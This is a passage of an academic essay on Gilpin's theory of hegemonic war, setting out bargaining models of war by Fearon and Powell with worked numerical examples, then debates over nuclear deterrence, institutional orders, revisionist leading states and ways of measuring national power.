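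This case comes very close to Gilpin's gap between power and prestige. Fearon even says that a rising state may seek war to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is still strong. But, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that two fully rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate. If a reputation lags only because nobody has looked at the latest figures, rational governments should correct the mistake. A lag can explain war between rational states only if it concerns facts that one side is hiding or cannot prove. Gilpin attributes the lag to the scarcity of events between great wars that test the old ranking. Given Fearon's limit, this explanation works best for things like the quality of troops, which outsiders can hardly judge before a battle.

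Fearon also shows that states can fight even when they agree about their relative strength, contrary to what Blainey thought. Suppose, in the transfer example, that both governments know the challenger has a 0.5 chance of winning, but the dominant state does not know how costly the challenger would find a war. The challenger may be tough, with a cost of 0.05, or reluctant, with a cost of 0.25. A tough challenger expects 0.45 from war and will accept nothing less, while a reluctant one expects 0.25 and will accept that.

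If the dominant state offers 0.45, both types accept and it keeps 0.55 for certain. If it offers 0.25, it keeps 0.75 when the challenger is reluctant but has to fight when the challenger is tough, which leaves it with 0.4 on average. Let t be the probability that the challenger is tough. The low offer is then worth

0.75 × (1 − t) + 0.4 × t = 0.75 − 0.35t

to the dominant state. This is more than 0.55 whenever t is below 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. A dominant state that thinks the two types equally likely will therefore make the low offer, even though it expects war half the time. It is neither foolish nor mistaken about the balance of power. It is taking a risk that pays on average, much as a seller risks losing a customer by asking a high price.

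Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) concludes from this kind of reasoning that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly random. In the example, an observer with the same information as the dominant state could give the odds of war but not say whether it would happen.

A tough challenger can try to prove itself by doing something a reluctant one would not dare do, such as mobilising its army. But such an act is convincing because it makes war more likely. Words alone had little effect in July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders knew Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight, and the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

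### Does the danger grow with the gap?

If war depends on hidden information, a larger mismatch between power and benefits might not change how likely war is. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, tried to settle a related dispute. One school held that peace is safest when power is evenly balanced, because no state can then demand too much. Its opponents, including Organski, thought peace was safest when one state is much stronger, because the weaker one would be foolish to fight. Powell saw that each side had noticed only one of two effects. When a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

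In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and either can accept, make a counteroffer or attack. Both know the probability that each would win a war, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the status quo, and shows that at most one of the two can be dissatisfied at any time. A dissatisfied state accepts the first offer or attacks rather than making a counteroffer, because further bargaining would prolong a status quo that it likes less than war.

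For costs that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, Powell derives a simple formula. As long as the gap between p and q is no more than a half,

probability of war = |p − q| − |p − q|²

Beyond that point the probability stays at a quarter. When the challenger's chance of winning matches its share, there is no war. If its chance is 0.5 and its share is 0.2, the gap is 0.3 and the probability of war is 0.3 − 0.09, or 21 per cent. A dominant state that offered nothing would face a 30 per cent risk, since that is the chance that the challenger's cost is below 0.3. But dominant states with high war costs of their own offer something, which lowers the average risk to 21 per cent.

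The figure of a quarter depends on the range of costs that Powell chose. His main finding, that the risk of war is lowest when benefits match power, holds whatever the states believe about each other's costs, provided that they do not like gambling for its own sake. Two equally powerful states are safe if they share the benefits equally, but in danger if one of them has nearly everything. Two states of very unequal power are also safe if their shares of the benefits are just as unequal.

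Powell notes that this result "echoes" Gilpin's explanation of hegemonic war, and it supports an important part of that explanation. Gilpin located the danger in a mismatch between power and the inherited order, while the two schools looked only at how evenly states share power. If Powell is right, whether parity is dangerous depends on what each state already holds. He suggests that this may be one reason statistical studies of parity and war have contradicted each other, since they generally did not account for the status quo.

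However, the model does not support Gilpin's claims about prestige. Both states know exactly how strong they are, so reputation always matches power. The division of benefits lags behind power instead, and that is enough for disequilibrium under Gilpin's general definition.

The finding also depends on how the states bargain. In an earlier model of Fearon's, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept or fight, and the probability of war does not depend on the balance of power. In Powell's model, states can make offers and counteroffers, which is closer to how governments handle a long dispute over the terms of an international order. But his model keeps the balance of power fixed, while shifts in that balance drive Gilpin's cycle.

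### What a rising state cannot promise

Hidden information is probably not the whole explanation. In models that rely on it, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always rather concede it than fight, however large the concession. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks this gives a strange account of 1939. Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted; it did not stumble into war by misjudging his demands and offering slightly too little. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell allows that Hitler's doubts about British resolve affected when the war began, but thinks the two countries would have fought eventually even if they had understood each other perfectly.

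Two sides that hide nothing from each other can still go to war if one of them cannot be trusted to keep a bargain. A shift in power can create this commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the challenger's chance of winning a war rises from p1 in the first period to p2 in the second. A war in the first period fixes each side's share of the prize for both periods, and each side bears its cost of war only once.

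If the dominant state attacks in the first period, it can expect 2(1 − p1) − d. If it waits, the most it can have in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the challenger will take no less than p2 − r, the amount it could then expect from fighting, so the dominant state can keep at most 1 − p2 + r. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2 − p2 + r, and the dominant state attacks if

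p2 − 2·p1 > d + r

Suppose the challenger's chance of winning a war starts at 0.1 and war costs each side 0.1. The dominant state can expect 1.7 from attacking now. If the challenger's chance will rise to 0.5, waiting is worth at most 1.6, so the dominant state attacks. If it will rise only to 0.35, waiting can be worth 1.75, so peace is possible.

Even in the first case, both states would prefer a deal. If the challenger took only 0.1 of the prize in each period, it would get 0.2 in total, twice what it could expect from a war in the first period, and the dominant state would get 1.8 rather than 1.7. But by the second period the challenger could expect 0.4 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.1. Even if the challenger sincerely promised to take only 0.1, both governments could foresee that it would want to break the promise.

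Fearon argues that a declining state may start a preventive war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. It fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, once its rival could demand more. It also need not doubt its rival's character, since any state in the rival's position would use its new strength in the same way. The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, the rival would gain nothing from its growing strength, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now.

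The dividing line also depends on who will set the terms in the second period. The calculation above assumes that the challenger will take only the minimum it would accept. If it can instead extract the most the dominant state would concede, it will take p2 + d, and the dominant state will attack whenever p2 is more than twice p1. A rise from 0.1 to 0.35 would then also lead to war. A dominant state therefore has more reason to fight before it declines if it expects to bargain badly afterward.

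In his 2006 article, Powell shows that in several kinds of commitment problem, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by fighting is about to increase, within a single period, by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the two-period example, the increase is p2 − 2·p1 and the saving is d + r. For a dispute that continues indefinitely, he assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize. A patient declining state then attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than f ÷ (1 − f) in one period. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points.

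A first-strike advantage can work in the same way. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, which suddenly shifts power toward the rival.

This condition is hard to reconcile with Gilpin's picture of slow decline. In the earlier example of uneven growth, the challenger's share of power rose from a third to a half over 18 years, or less than one percentage point a year. If its chance of winning followed its share of power, and the two states could revise their agreements every year, the change would be far too slow to make a war worthwhile. The dominant state could avoid war by giving up a little more each year.

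Slow growth can still lead to war in several ways, but each requires something besides the growth itself. Agreements may be so hard to reopen that a period lasts for decades, so that many small changes arrive together. A new weapon may shift the balance abruptly. Leaders may also expect a war to do little damage. If they think it will destroy only 2 per cent of the prize, a jump of just over 2 points is enough to tempt them. This fits Gilpin's view that leaders start hegemonic wars believing they will be short or limited.

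Fearon suggests that a rising state could reassure its rival by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He sees an example in the old practice of "compensation", by which European powers that gained territory allowed others to gain some too. This works only if the state can transfer what makes it powerful, as it can with land but not with an educated population or an efficient tax system.

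Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power. In most bargaining models, fighting is expensive but preparing to fight costs nothing. If states must instead pay for deterrence every year, one of them may decide that a single war would be cheaper. When both states are very patient, this happens if a war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two states together spend on arms. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. This is the bargaining explanation closest to Gilpin's description of a leading state whose burdens have outgrown its resources.

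Governments are not single actors, either. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction expects a victorious war to improve its chances of staying in power. It may then refuse a settlement that would be good for the country, because its domestic rivals cannot commit to rewarding it after it loses office. A dominant state might refuse to make concessions more because of this domestic rivalry than because of the balance of power abroad.

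### If leadership cannot be shared

Defenders of Gilpin can object that states cannot divide the prize in a hegemonic war as they can a territory or a trade concession. Perhaps only one state can lead the system for long, as Gilpin's doubts about systems with two leaders suggest. If the dominant state has to choose between leading and not leading, the transfer of 0.2 that kept the peace earlier may not be possible.

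Fearon answers that most international disputes involve many issues, so a state can give way on one in return for something on another. States can also pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Leadership of a system seems well suited to such bargains, since it includes privileges in trade, rights over territory, influence in particular regions and a say in making the rules. Fearon admits that compromise can be impossible in practice. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody suggested that the candidates take turns. But he thinks domestic politics or convention usually prevents compromise in such cases, rather than the nature of the thing in dispute.

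Powell goes further, arguing that even an indivisible prize leaves room for an agreement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that leadership is all or nothing and worth 1 to each state, that each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and that fighting would leave each worse off by 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each state. Tossing a coin for the leadership would be worth 0.5 to each, because it offers the same chance of winning without the losses from fighting.

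No great power has offered to settle its standing by a coin toss, because the loser would still have its army and its even chance of winning a war, and so would have reason to ignore the result. Powell compares the problem to arbitration between two companies, which saves them the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. He concludes that indivisibility is a form of commitment problem and does not explain war by itself.

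A decisive victory takes away the loser's means of reopening the question of who leads, which no lottery or treaty can do. This may be part of the reason Gilpin treats victory as such an important source of the right to rule. But if the real difficulty is that nobody can enforce the result of a lottery or treaty, then anything that makes promises easier to keep should reduce the danger of war, even if leadership remains indivisible.

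Gilpin's other reply is that concessions damage prestige, which would make the transfer of 0.2 more expensive than it looked.

How much this matters depends on who gains the lost prestige. If the challenger gains all of it, the two states have one more thing to divide. Suppose that any concession also transfers prestige worth 0.05. The challenger would then be satisfied with 0.15 of the original prize, and the dominant state would be exactly as well off as under the original settlement. But if third parties gain the prestige, such as other rivals, the two states together lose something by settling. In the example, the dominant state has 0.6 after the transfer and could expect 0.4 from war, so it would rather fight if its losses to third parties exceeded 0.2. This comparison still overstates the case for war, because the dominant state would lose the war half the time, and defeat would harm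 its reputation more than a concession would.

Fearon describes a similar problem, in which a government may fight because settling one dispute would convince other states that it finds war very costly. He mentions that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. But the argument works only because other states are unsure how costly the government finds war. If they already knew, they would learn nothing from a concession and would not make new demands because of it. Gilpin's point about prestige therefore gives a leader a good reason to fight when its reputation is inflated and other states are watching, but a weak one when everyone already knows that it has declined.

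How much each concession changes the odds of victory also matters. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the states never fight, even though each concession makes the next demand harder for the weaker state to resist. They may fight if a small concession changes the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass could.

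Neither Fearon nor Powell applies this model to prestige, but the same reasoning should hold if a loss of reputation makes a state easier to coerce. A dominant state has little reason to fight over any one concession if each lowers its reputation only a little. A single conspicuous retreat would be much more dangerous, because every rival would revise its opinion at once. Gilpin observed that a state loses more prestige by retreating under threat than by choice, which suggests conceding early and in small steps. The dominant state may still find this policy unattractive. In Fearon's model, conceding avoids war, but the challenger demands so much each time that the conceding state ends up no better off than if it had fought.

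## The view that international orders can now change without a general war

On the eve of the Second World War, E. H. Carr argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* that the states that benefit most from an international order should let rising states change it by agreement. Some later writers go further and think that nuclear weapons have broken the link between shifts in power and general war, meaning a war that draws in most of the great powers. Others credit open trade and common institutions, or a deeper change in the world that states live in. If any of them is right, a gap between power and prestige can still open, but it will either close without a general war or stay open.

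### Carr's case for peaceful change

Carr thought that peaceful change required a challenger able to threaten the dominant states, which would otherwise have no reason to give anything up. It also required generosity from the dominant states. Because they gain most from existing arrangements, he thought they had a moral duty to make the larger concessions. Borders, treaties and trading rules would then come back into line with the distribution of power without a war. An essay in Russia in Global Affairs quotes him as saying that simply defending the status quo ends in war "as surely as rigid conservatism will end in revolution".

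Concessions are hard to time, because the dominant state has no reason to make them while the challenger is weak and may be afraid to once the challenger is strong. In Carr's account of the 1930s, which Gilpin summarises, the Versailles treaty had disarmed Germany, so at first Germany could not back its demands with force, and Britain and France saw no need to meet them. Once Germany had rearmed, they offered concessions that might have satisfied it a few years earlier, but by then it wanted more and took the offers as a sign of weakness. Gilpin finds the same problem in Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that Athens can no longer safely give up its empire, because every subject that left would go over to Sparta.

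Gilpin still thought that states often settled disputes peacefully. In the 1970s, OPEC's oil-exporting countries took control of the world petroleum market from American and other companies. Gilpin called this the greatest forced redistribution of wealth in history. The United States tolerated it, partly because two leading OPEC members, Iran and Saudi Arabia, were its allies, and partly because the change did not seem to threaten its security or its leading position. In his 1988 article, Gilpin defines a stable system as one that can absorb any change that does not threaten the vital interests of the dominant states.

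A change in who governs the system is much harder to arrange. Gilpin knew of no dominant power that had willingly handed control of a system to a rising power to avoid war, and no rising power that had failed to press its advantage. People want peace, but they also care who will be in charge of it. Even Carr, Gilpin points out, did not want Germany or Japan to take Britain's place. Carr hoped the United States would do so, alone or in partnership with Britain, because he thought both countries tolerant.

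Leadership passed from Britain to the United States without a war between them. According to the essay in Russia in Global Affairs, Britain had become too weak to both defend its own interests and manage the system, and it grudgingly decided to pass leadership on. The United States did not want to take on the burden of the role until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The transfer is consistent with Gilpin's statement, because Britain lost its position through the struggle with Germany and did not surrender it to avoid a war with America. But it also shows that a new leader can take over without defeating the old one. In addition, the record Gilpin relied on ends in 1945, before any two great powers could destroy each other within hours.

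### Nuclear weapons and the price of general war

Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), credited nuclear weapons with what he thought was an unprecedented peace among the strongest states. He argued that a country can win a war in two senses. It may end the war better off than it began, or it may only end up better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the second sense, because a Nazi triumph would have been worse. No country could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense.

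Only the second sense matters in the bargaining model. In the earlier example, a challenger with an even chance of winning was ready to fight at a cost of 0.1. Suppose instead that war costs each side 2, twice the value of the prize. War is then worth −1.5 to each side. Even certain victory would leave the challenger with −1, so no shift in power can make war attractive to it. Preventive war becomes unattractive for the same reason.

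Nuclear weapons may prevent hegemonic war but leave the disequilibrium in place. In the example above, the dominant state gave up an extra 0.2 because the challenger could credibly threaten to fight. Without that threat, the division of benefits can stay the same however far power has shifted, and Carr's requirement of pressure on the dominant states is not met. Gilpin made much the same point by citing Henry Kissinger's observation that diplomats used to accept compromises because they expected deadlock to lead to battle.

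Nuclear weapons also make it harder for a war to settle anything. A nuclear power that is losing a war can still destroy the winner, which is why Gilpin regarded these weapons as an insurance policy against ultimate disaster. A hegemonic war between nuclear powers could hardly produce the clear ranking of states that, in his theory, makes the next peace possible.

John Mueller, another political scientist, doubted that nuclear weapons had made the difference. He thought modern conventional war was already terrible enough to deter governments, just as a person who finds life even slightly worthwhile will no more jump from a fifth floor than from a fiftieth. Jervis replied that the Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it but not their countries, where most people survived and many later prospered. He suggested that the Russians may even have thought the war worth their losses,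 given the prestige, influence and relative power it brought them. Governments fighting with conventional weapons can also hope for a quick victory, like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967. If that hope fails, they have time to negotiate before their losses become intolerable, whereas a nuclear exchange could ruin both sides within days or hours.

Waltz and Gilpin disagreed about which side the stalemate favours. Waltz, whom Gilpin quotes, wrote that force had become "more useful than ever for upholding the status quo, though not for changing it". Gilpin feared that a rising state could use limited force to take one strategic territory or source of raw materials at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war, until the dominant state fell to second place.

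Suppose the challenger seizes a piece of the prize worth 0.05, and retaking it would carry a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which the dominant state would lose 2. The expected loss from retaking it is 0.1, which is more than the piece is worth, so the dominant state lets it go. Six such seizures raise the challenger's share from 0.2 to 0.5. But if seizing the piece carried the same risk for the challenger, it would not try. Waltz is right if the challenger has to take the dangerous step, and Gilpin is right if the defender does. Which side has to take that step may depend on the conventional forces already in place.

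Nuclear weapons had failed to deter plenty of violence by 1988. Jervis mentions border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers, and the Syrian attack of 1973 that nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights. Vietnam conquered Cambodia and China attacked Vietnam, although each victim had a nuclear-armed ally. These conflicts show that limited war remained possible, but none of them changed who led the system, so they leave open whether a series of such wars could do what Gilpin feared.

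A war that nobody chose is also still possible. Jervis allowed that war could start by accident, through loss of control, or because leaders who expect to lose think the alternative is even worse. D'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, narrows the danger to a self-fulfilling prophecy in which one side becomes convinced that the other is about to strike. This resembles Gilpin's account, in which leaders at the start of hegemonic wars have usually expected a much smaller conflict.

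Nuclear weapons may have kept the peace between great powers without making their competition milder. Believers in a "nuclear revolution" often expect both effects. In the version of the theory that Avey (2023) summarises, states that cannot conquer one another should feel secure, give up arms races and care less about allies and strategic territory. Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have all disputed central parts of this theory in books since 2020. Their doubts are understandable, because Washington and Moscow kept building weapons long after each could destroy the other.

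In 1981 Gilpin wrote that the case "must remain inconclusive", because the superpowers had never confronted each other when a vital interest of either was directly at stake. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to such a test than he allows. Jervis reads it as a compromise, in which President Kennedy preferred to offer inducements rather than push the Soviet Union as hard as he could. The Cold War later ended without a harder test, so the long peace is good evidence of caution but weaker evidence of what a leading state would do when facing the loss of its position.

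### An order that rising states can join

Deterrence gives a challenger a reason not to fight for a better position, and the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the challenger may not need to fight. In *After Victory* (2001) he held that the winner of a major war can make its lead last longer by accepting institutional limits on its own power. His introduction to *Power, order, and change in world politics* (2014), a collection of essays responding to Gilpin, summarises a later version of the argument. In this version, an order lasts if one or more powerful states support it, if other states see its rules as at least partly legitimate, and if it solves problems or provides services for its members. Ikenberry thinks that the American-led order meets these conditions well enough to last longer than many people suppose, and that China may keep growing for decades without any workable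 alternative appearing.

Gilpin also mentioned legitimacy and useful services, but he gave victory in war by far the most weight. If Ikenberry is right to weigh them differently, the leader's right to rule need not expire as memories of the last war fade. David Lake, whose chapter Ikenberry also summarises, adds that open coercion is rare in world politics and that states mostly comply because they accept the leader's authority. He thinks liberal democracies have been the most successful leaders of the past two centuries because their constitutions limit how far they can abuse their power. Over time, groups in many countries acquire a stake in the order and want to keep it. Lake offers this as a reason there is so little "war and change" in the contemporary world.

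The essay in Russia in Global Affairs makes the case from the rising state's side. A rising power is, by definition, doing better than everyone else under the existing rules, so it would be odd for it to risk all its gains in a global war only to replace those rules with untested ones that it would have to pay to set up and manage. Prestige also brings obligations, because other states expect more help from a higher-ranked country. The essay cites formal models in which steadily rising states delay their demands for status until their growth is about to slow or reverse.

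On this view, the dangerous moment comes later than Gilpin's theory might suggest. A patient challenger could tolerate having less prestige than its power warranted, and press its claims only when it stopped gaining power relative to the dominant state. The risk of war would then be low while the challenger's economy grew rapidly and would rise if that growth slumped.

One weakness of the argument is that a state can profit from an order and still want to run it. Gilpin distinguished between changing a system to make everyone richer through greater efficiency and changing it to take a larger share even if the total shrinks. He accepted that the first motive had become much more important in modern times, but saw no guarantee that this would last. Two world wars followed the geographer Halford Mackinder's 1904 prediction that the struggle for efficiency would replace the struggle for territory,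 because expansion now cost more than it could bring in.

Trade can also make governments anxious about access to markets and raw materials. Gilpin thought that economic interdependence covered less of the world in 1981 than in the late nineteenth century, since the Soviet bloc stood outside it. That comparison is out of date now that China is one of the largest trading nations. His other objection, that Europe's extensive trade before 1914 did not keep it at peace, is harder to answer.

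Rising states may also not want to join the existing order. Charles Kupchan, in another chapter that Ikenberry summarises, compares Ottoman, imperial Chinese, British and American leadership and concludes that every leading state builds its own culture and political ideals into its order. Rules that Americans regard as universal may look American to others, and Kupchan expects the next powers to bring their own values and create a more varied, regional world. If so, a rising state's satisfaction with its trade is weak evidence that it is satisfied with the order as a whole. Resentment can also build over narrower matters, such as voting shares in the International Monetary Fund.

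William Wohlforth's *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) examines the other side of the gap, the supposed decline of the leader. Gilpin held that leading tends to weaken a state. In Ikenberry's summary, Wohlforth answers that scholars have mixed up two kinds of decline. Some decline would happen anyway, as when poorer countries adopt existing technology and catch up. The rest comes from the burdens of leading, and Wohlforth finds the evidence for this weak. More recent research suggests that leaders can even use their position to slow their decline. He therefore warns the United States against hasty retrenchment. If he is right, the gap should open more slowly than Gilpin's assumption of ever-rising costs implies, although even skilful leadership would not stop a much more populous country from catching up.

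### Has the system itself changed?

Buzan (2014), in *Brilliant but now wrong*, objects to Gilpin's claim that the nature of international relations has not changed fundamentally over the millennia, an assumption on which the whole cycle depends. Writing from sociology and historical sociology, Buzan argues that this leaves out the deepest kind of change. If structure means the distribution of power, the only change left to study is the rise and fall of leading states, and history looks like an endless series of hegemonic wars. Gilpin did define a deeper kind of change, which he called systems change, but he did not build his theory around it. Ikenberry likewise observes that states, capitalism, technology, violence and ideas evolve over the centuries and do not move in cycles.

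The end of the colonial empires illustrates the objection. The essay in Russia in Global Affairs describes the First World War as a contest over relative position, which the powers of the day measured in borders, colonies and military and naval strength. Gilpin lists decolonisation among the upheavals that the post-war system absorbed, and by 1981 he counted about 150 sovereign states. A rising power today cannot ask for a share of the colonies, because hardly any remain and few governments would accept the claim. By Gilpin's definitions, the replacement of empires by nation-states is a systems change. A theory about which state leads can miss that change, even if it correctly identifies the United States as the leader throughout.

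Gilpin anticipated this kind of criticism and conceded that if world politics had undergone a qualitative transformation, he would have to discard his model and the historical evidence for it. He had in mind the sociologist Alex Inkeles's view that a uniform world culture was emerging. Gilpin replied that modern transport and communications had united the planet physically but not morally. The West had tried to impose its way of life on other cultures, and Bolshevism and the revival of Islam showed how many people rejected it. Nationalism was spreading, and the newer nations had recently fought six wars among themselves. He thought common problems might divide people further, as fears about overpopulation and raw materials had fed imperialism before both world wars.

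He did think that governments learn from experience, but they learn different things at different times. The lesson of Munich was the danger of misplaced trust, while the lesson of West Germany's experience in the European Community was the benefits of cooperation. Some Americans concluded from Vietnam that intervention was wrong and too expensive, and others that it had been half-hearted.

These are good replies to Inkeles, but they only partly answer Buzan. A critic can show that the system has changed without showing that people have become friendlier or more alike. The spread of nationalism may be one such change, because it makes foreign rule harder to impose and so reduces the value of some of the traditional prizes of hegemonic war. It may not make war over leadership less likely, though, because it can also make a government less willing to compromise over its rank.

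Jonathan Kirshner's *Gilpin approaches War and Change* (2014) makes the simpler complaint that Gilpin's structural "machine expected hegemonic war, and the machine was wrong". Gilpin wrote during the alarm of the late 1970s about American decline and the Soviet challenge. His epilogue is cautiously optimistic, but Kirshner finds that it contradicts the pessimistic logic of the earlier chapters.

This is slightly unfair. Gilpin used the epilogue to ask whether the conditions that had preceded earlier wars were present, and found most of them missing. The military balance was holding, and no third power had upset it. The world had not split into two hostile camps, and the superpowers' allies were not independent enough to drag them into a war. Both superpowers also believed that history was on their side, so neither felt that it had to fight now or lose for ever. He even suggested that détente,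 the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, might prove to be an unprecedented example of peaceful change.

Kirshner still has a point, because most of this reasoning concerns politics, beliefs and circumstances, and very little of it comes from the five assumptions about costs and benefits. Ikenberry reports that Kirshner would keep the book but read it with more attention to history, ideology and leaders' choices. That reading better explains why a shift in power may pass without war, but it makes the book less useful for predicting whether a particular shift will.

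### Evading an order or discrediting it

A rising state that finds war too destructive and the existing order unsatisfactory can try to weaken the order instead. In *After Unipolarity*, Schweller and Pu (2011) ask why other powers did not combine against the United States when it became the only superpower. They argue that building a counterweight means overturning the existing structure, so any state that tries it will look like an aggressor. A challenger first has to undermine the leader's authority by arguing against it and making it harder to exercise. Emerging powers may then act as supporters of the order, spoilers, or shirkers who leave the work of maintaining it to others.

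In 2011, Schweller and Pu thought that China had several competing visions of a new order but no fixed blueprint. In *Pax Sinica*, Leonard (2026) reports that Chinese thinkers still tend not to dwell on the details of a China-led order, though Western leaders fear one. However, an order can lose authority even if no one has designed a replacement.

Schweller (2014), in *China's Aspirations and the Clash of Nationalisms in East Asia*, connects this process to the gap between power and prestige. As power shifts, the ranking of states becomes ambiguous, and rising states begin to question it years before any of them catches up with the leader. A campaign against the leader's legitimacy might bring reputations into line with actual power without a military confrontation. But Schweller describes this campaign as a phase that prepares for a hostile coalition, so it may come before a military confrontation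 and does not necessarily replace it.

Evasion is less confrontational. According to the essay in Russia in Global Affairs, China gives foreign aid without the human-rights conditions that Western donors attach, and nobody will go to war over this. Rising states can also set up their own institutions. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to create a development bank and a reserve fund. China was also promoting an Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, to which it had pledged $50 billion, with another $50 billion expected from other sources. The older Asian Development Bank had $78 billion in capital. The new infrastructure bank would lend without many of the older banks' environmental rules and protections for people displaced by projects.

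The essay treats demands for territory as much more dangerous than demands for new rules or a say in decisions, because two states cannot both govern the same island, while two banks can lend in the same region. Schweller's own examples fall between peaceful evasion and war. In November 2013 China declared an air defence zone over islands that Japan administers, and in 2014 a Chinese oil rig drilled for weeks in waters that Vietnam claims. These actions resemble the piecemeal tactics that Gilpin worried about, but they are far too small to decide which state leads the system.

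A dominant state would like to know how far such demands will go. The essay in Russia in Global Affairs distinguishes states with limited aims, whose support the leader can win with reasonable concessions, from revolutionary states, which concessions only encourage. It also distinguishes states that gamble from cautious opportunists, and peaceful methods from violent ones. These distinctions improve on treating every rising power as a threat. But a patient revolutionary state may at first make the same demands as a moderate one, which is why Carr's policy failed in the 1930s.

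Schweller also disagrees with the essay about when China will become assertive. The essay predicts that China will be content while it is rising and more demanding once it stops, but Schweller expects nationalism to make it assertive in either case. If he is right, governments should not count on a long quiet period in which to reform the order.

### When the dominant state rewrites the rules

On 15 August 1971 the United States announced a new economic policy and, as Gilpin puts it, forced changes in the rules of international trade and money that would benefit the American economy. He lists this among the ways a leader under strain can find new resources. But the United States was also revising an order it had built, which fits awkwardly with his theory that the dominant state defends the status quo.

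The essay in Russia in Global Affairs generalizes this point. It argues that dominant states are best placed to change a system and have the strongest motives to do so, and that the United States has been the "true revisionist" since the end of the Cold War. Its main evidence is the doctrine of President George W. Bush, which endorsed spreading democracy by military intervention. This conflicted with the principle that states govern themselves. The doctrine also accepted preventive war against threats that had not yet fully formed and, in the essay's reading, exempted the United States from rules that bound everyone else. Brazil, India and China mostly defended the existing rules on security.

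American policy in 2025 made the question more pressing. The United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, departing from trade rules that it had done more than any other country to write, and gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A leader that thinks the order does it more harm than good has much the same motive to change it as a dissatisfied challenger. It also has an advantage the challenger lacks, because other countries still depend on its market and protection. Like a state considering preventive war, it may prefer to act before that advantage shrinks.

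This behaviour is consistent with Gilpin's basic assumption that any state will try to change the system if it expects to gain. It contradicts the simpler story in which rising states attack the order and declining ones protect it. It is a bigger problem for Organski's theory than for Gilpin's, because Organski expected the leading state to be satisfied and the challenger to be dissatisfied.

A revisionist leader also weakens the institutional argument for peace. In Ikenberry's account, states stay in the order because its rules are legitimate and its services are useful, so they have less reason to stay if the leader withdraws both. Schweller and Pu argue that a challenger must discredit the leader before opposing it, or the challenger will look like an aggressor. If the leader breaks its own rules, a rising state can oppose it in the name of the existing order, and governments that would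 once have feared a challenge to that order may side with the challenger.

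## Whether the gap can be measured before a war

All of these arguments assume that somebody can tell, before a war breaks out, how far power has moved away from prestige and the rules. But Gilpin writes that power and prestige are "known only when they are tested, especially on the field of battle". If so, critics can fairly call the explanation circular. A historian can attribute any great war to a gap that only the war revealed and, when no war comes, can say that there was no gap or that nobody had noticed it yet.

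Gilpin partly answers this objection. He claims that nobody can know power and prestige "absolutely" by calculation beforehand, which leaves room for rough estimates. He also defines power as capabilities, many of which can be counted in peacetime. In his preface he says that social scientists must choose between explaining trivial matters exactly and treating important ones imprecisely, and that he has chosen the important ones. That is reasonable for a book of ideas, but the objection stands until someone measures both power and prestige without looking at the war. Political scientists have tried to do this since the 1960s, but as *Influence Networks in International Relations* (2017) points out, they have no agreed way to measure power and little agreement on what it is.

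### Two ways of counting power

Scholars of war most often measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflict. The index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's score is its average share of the world total across the six. In 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14. China had moved ahead in the 1990s, when its economy was still far smaller than America's. The index also puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet state collapsed.

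The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such indices count gross resources when they should count net ones. A country has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use anything against a rival, so a large, poor country may have little to spare. Since nobody has kept accounts of these costs for two centuries, Beckley uses a rough substitute, a country's gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by its GDP per person:

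GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

CINC treats a larger population as a source of strength, while Beckley's formula divides by it. In 2024 the United States produced about $29 trillion, or $86,000 a person, and China about $19 trillion, or $13,000 a person. On Beckley's measure, the United States was about ten times as strong as China. If the calculation allows for lower prices in China, the ratio falls to about 2.4.

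The two measures give very different dates for a power transition. China passed the United States on CINC about thirty years ago but may never pass it on Beckley's measure. Because China has about four times as many people, its economy would have to be about twice as large as the American one to draw level on that measure.

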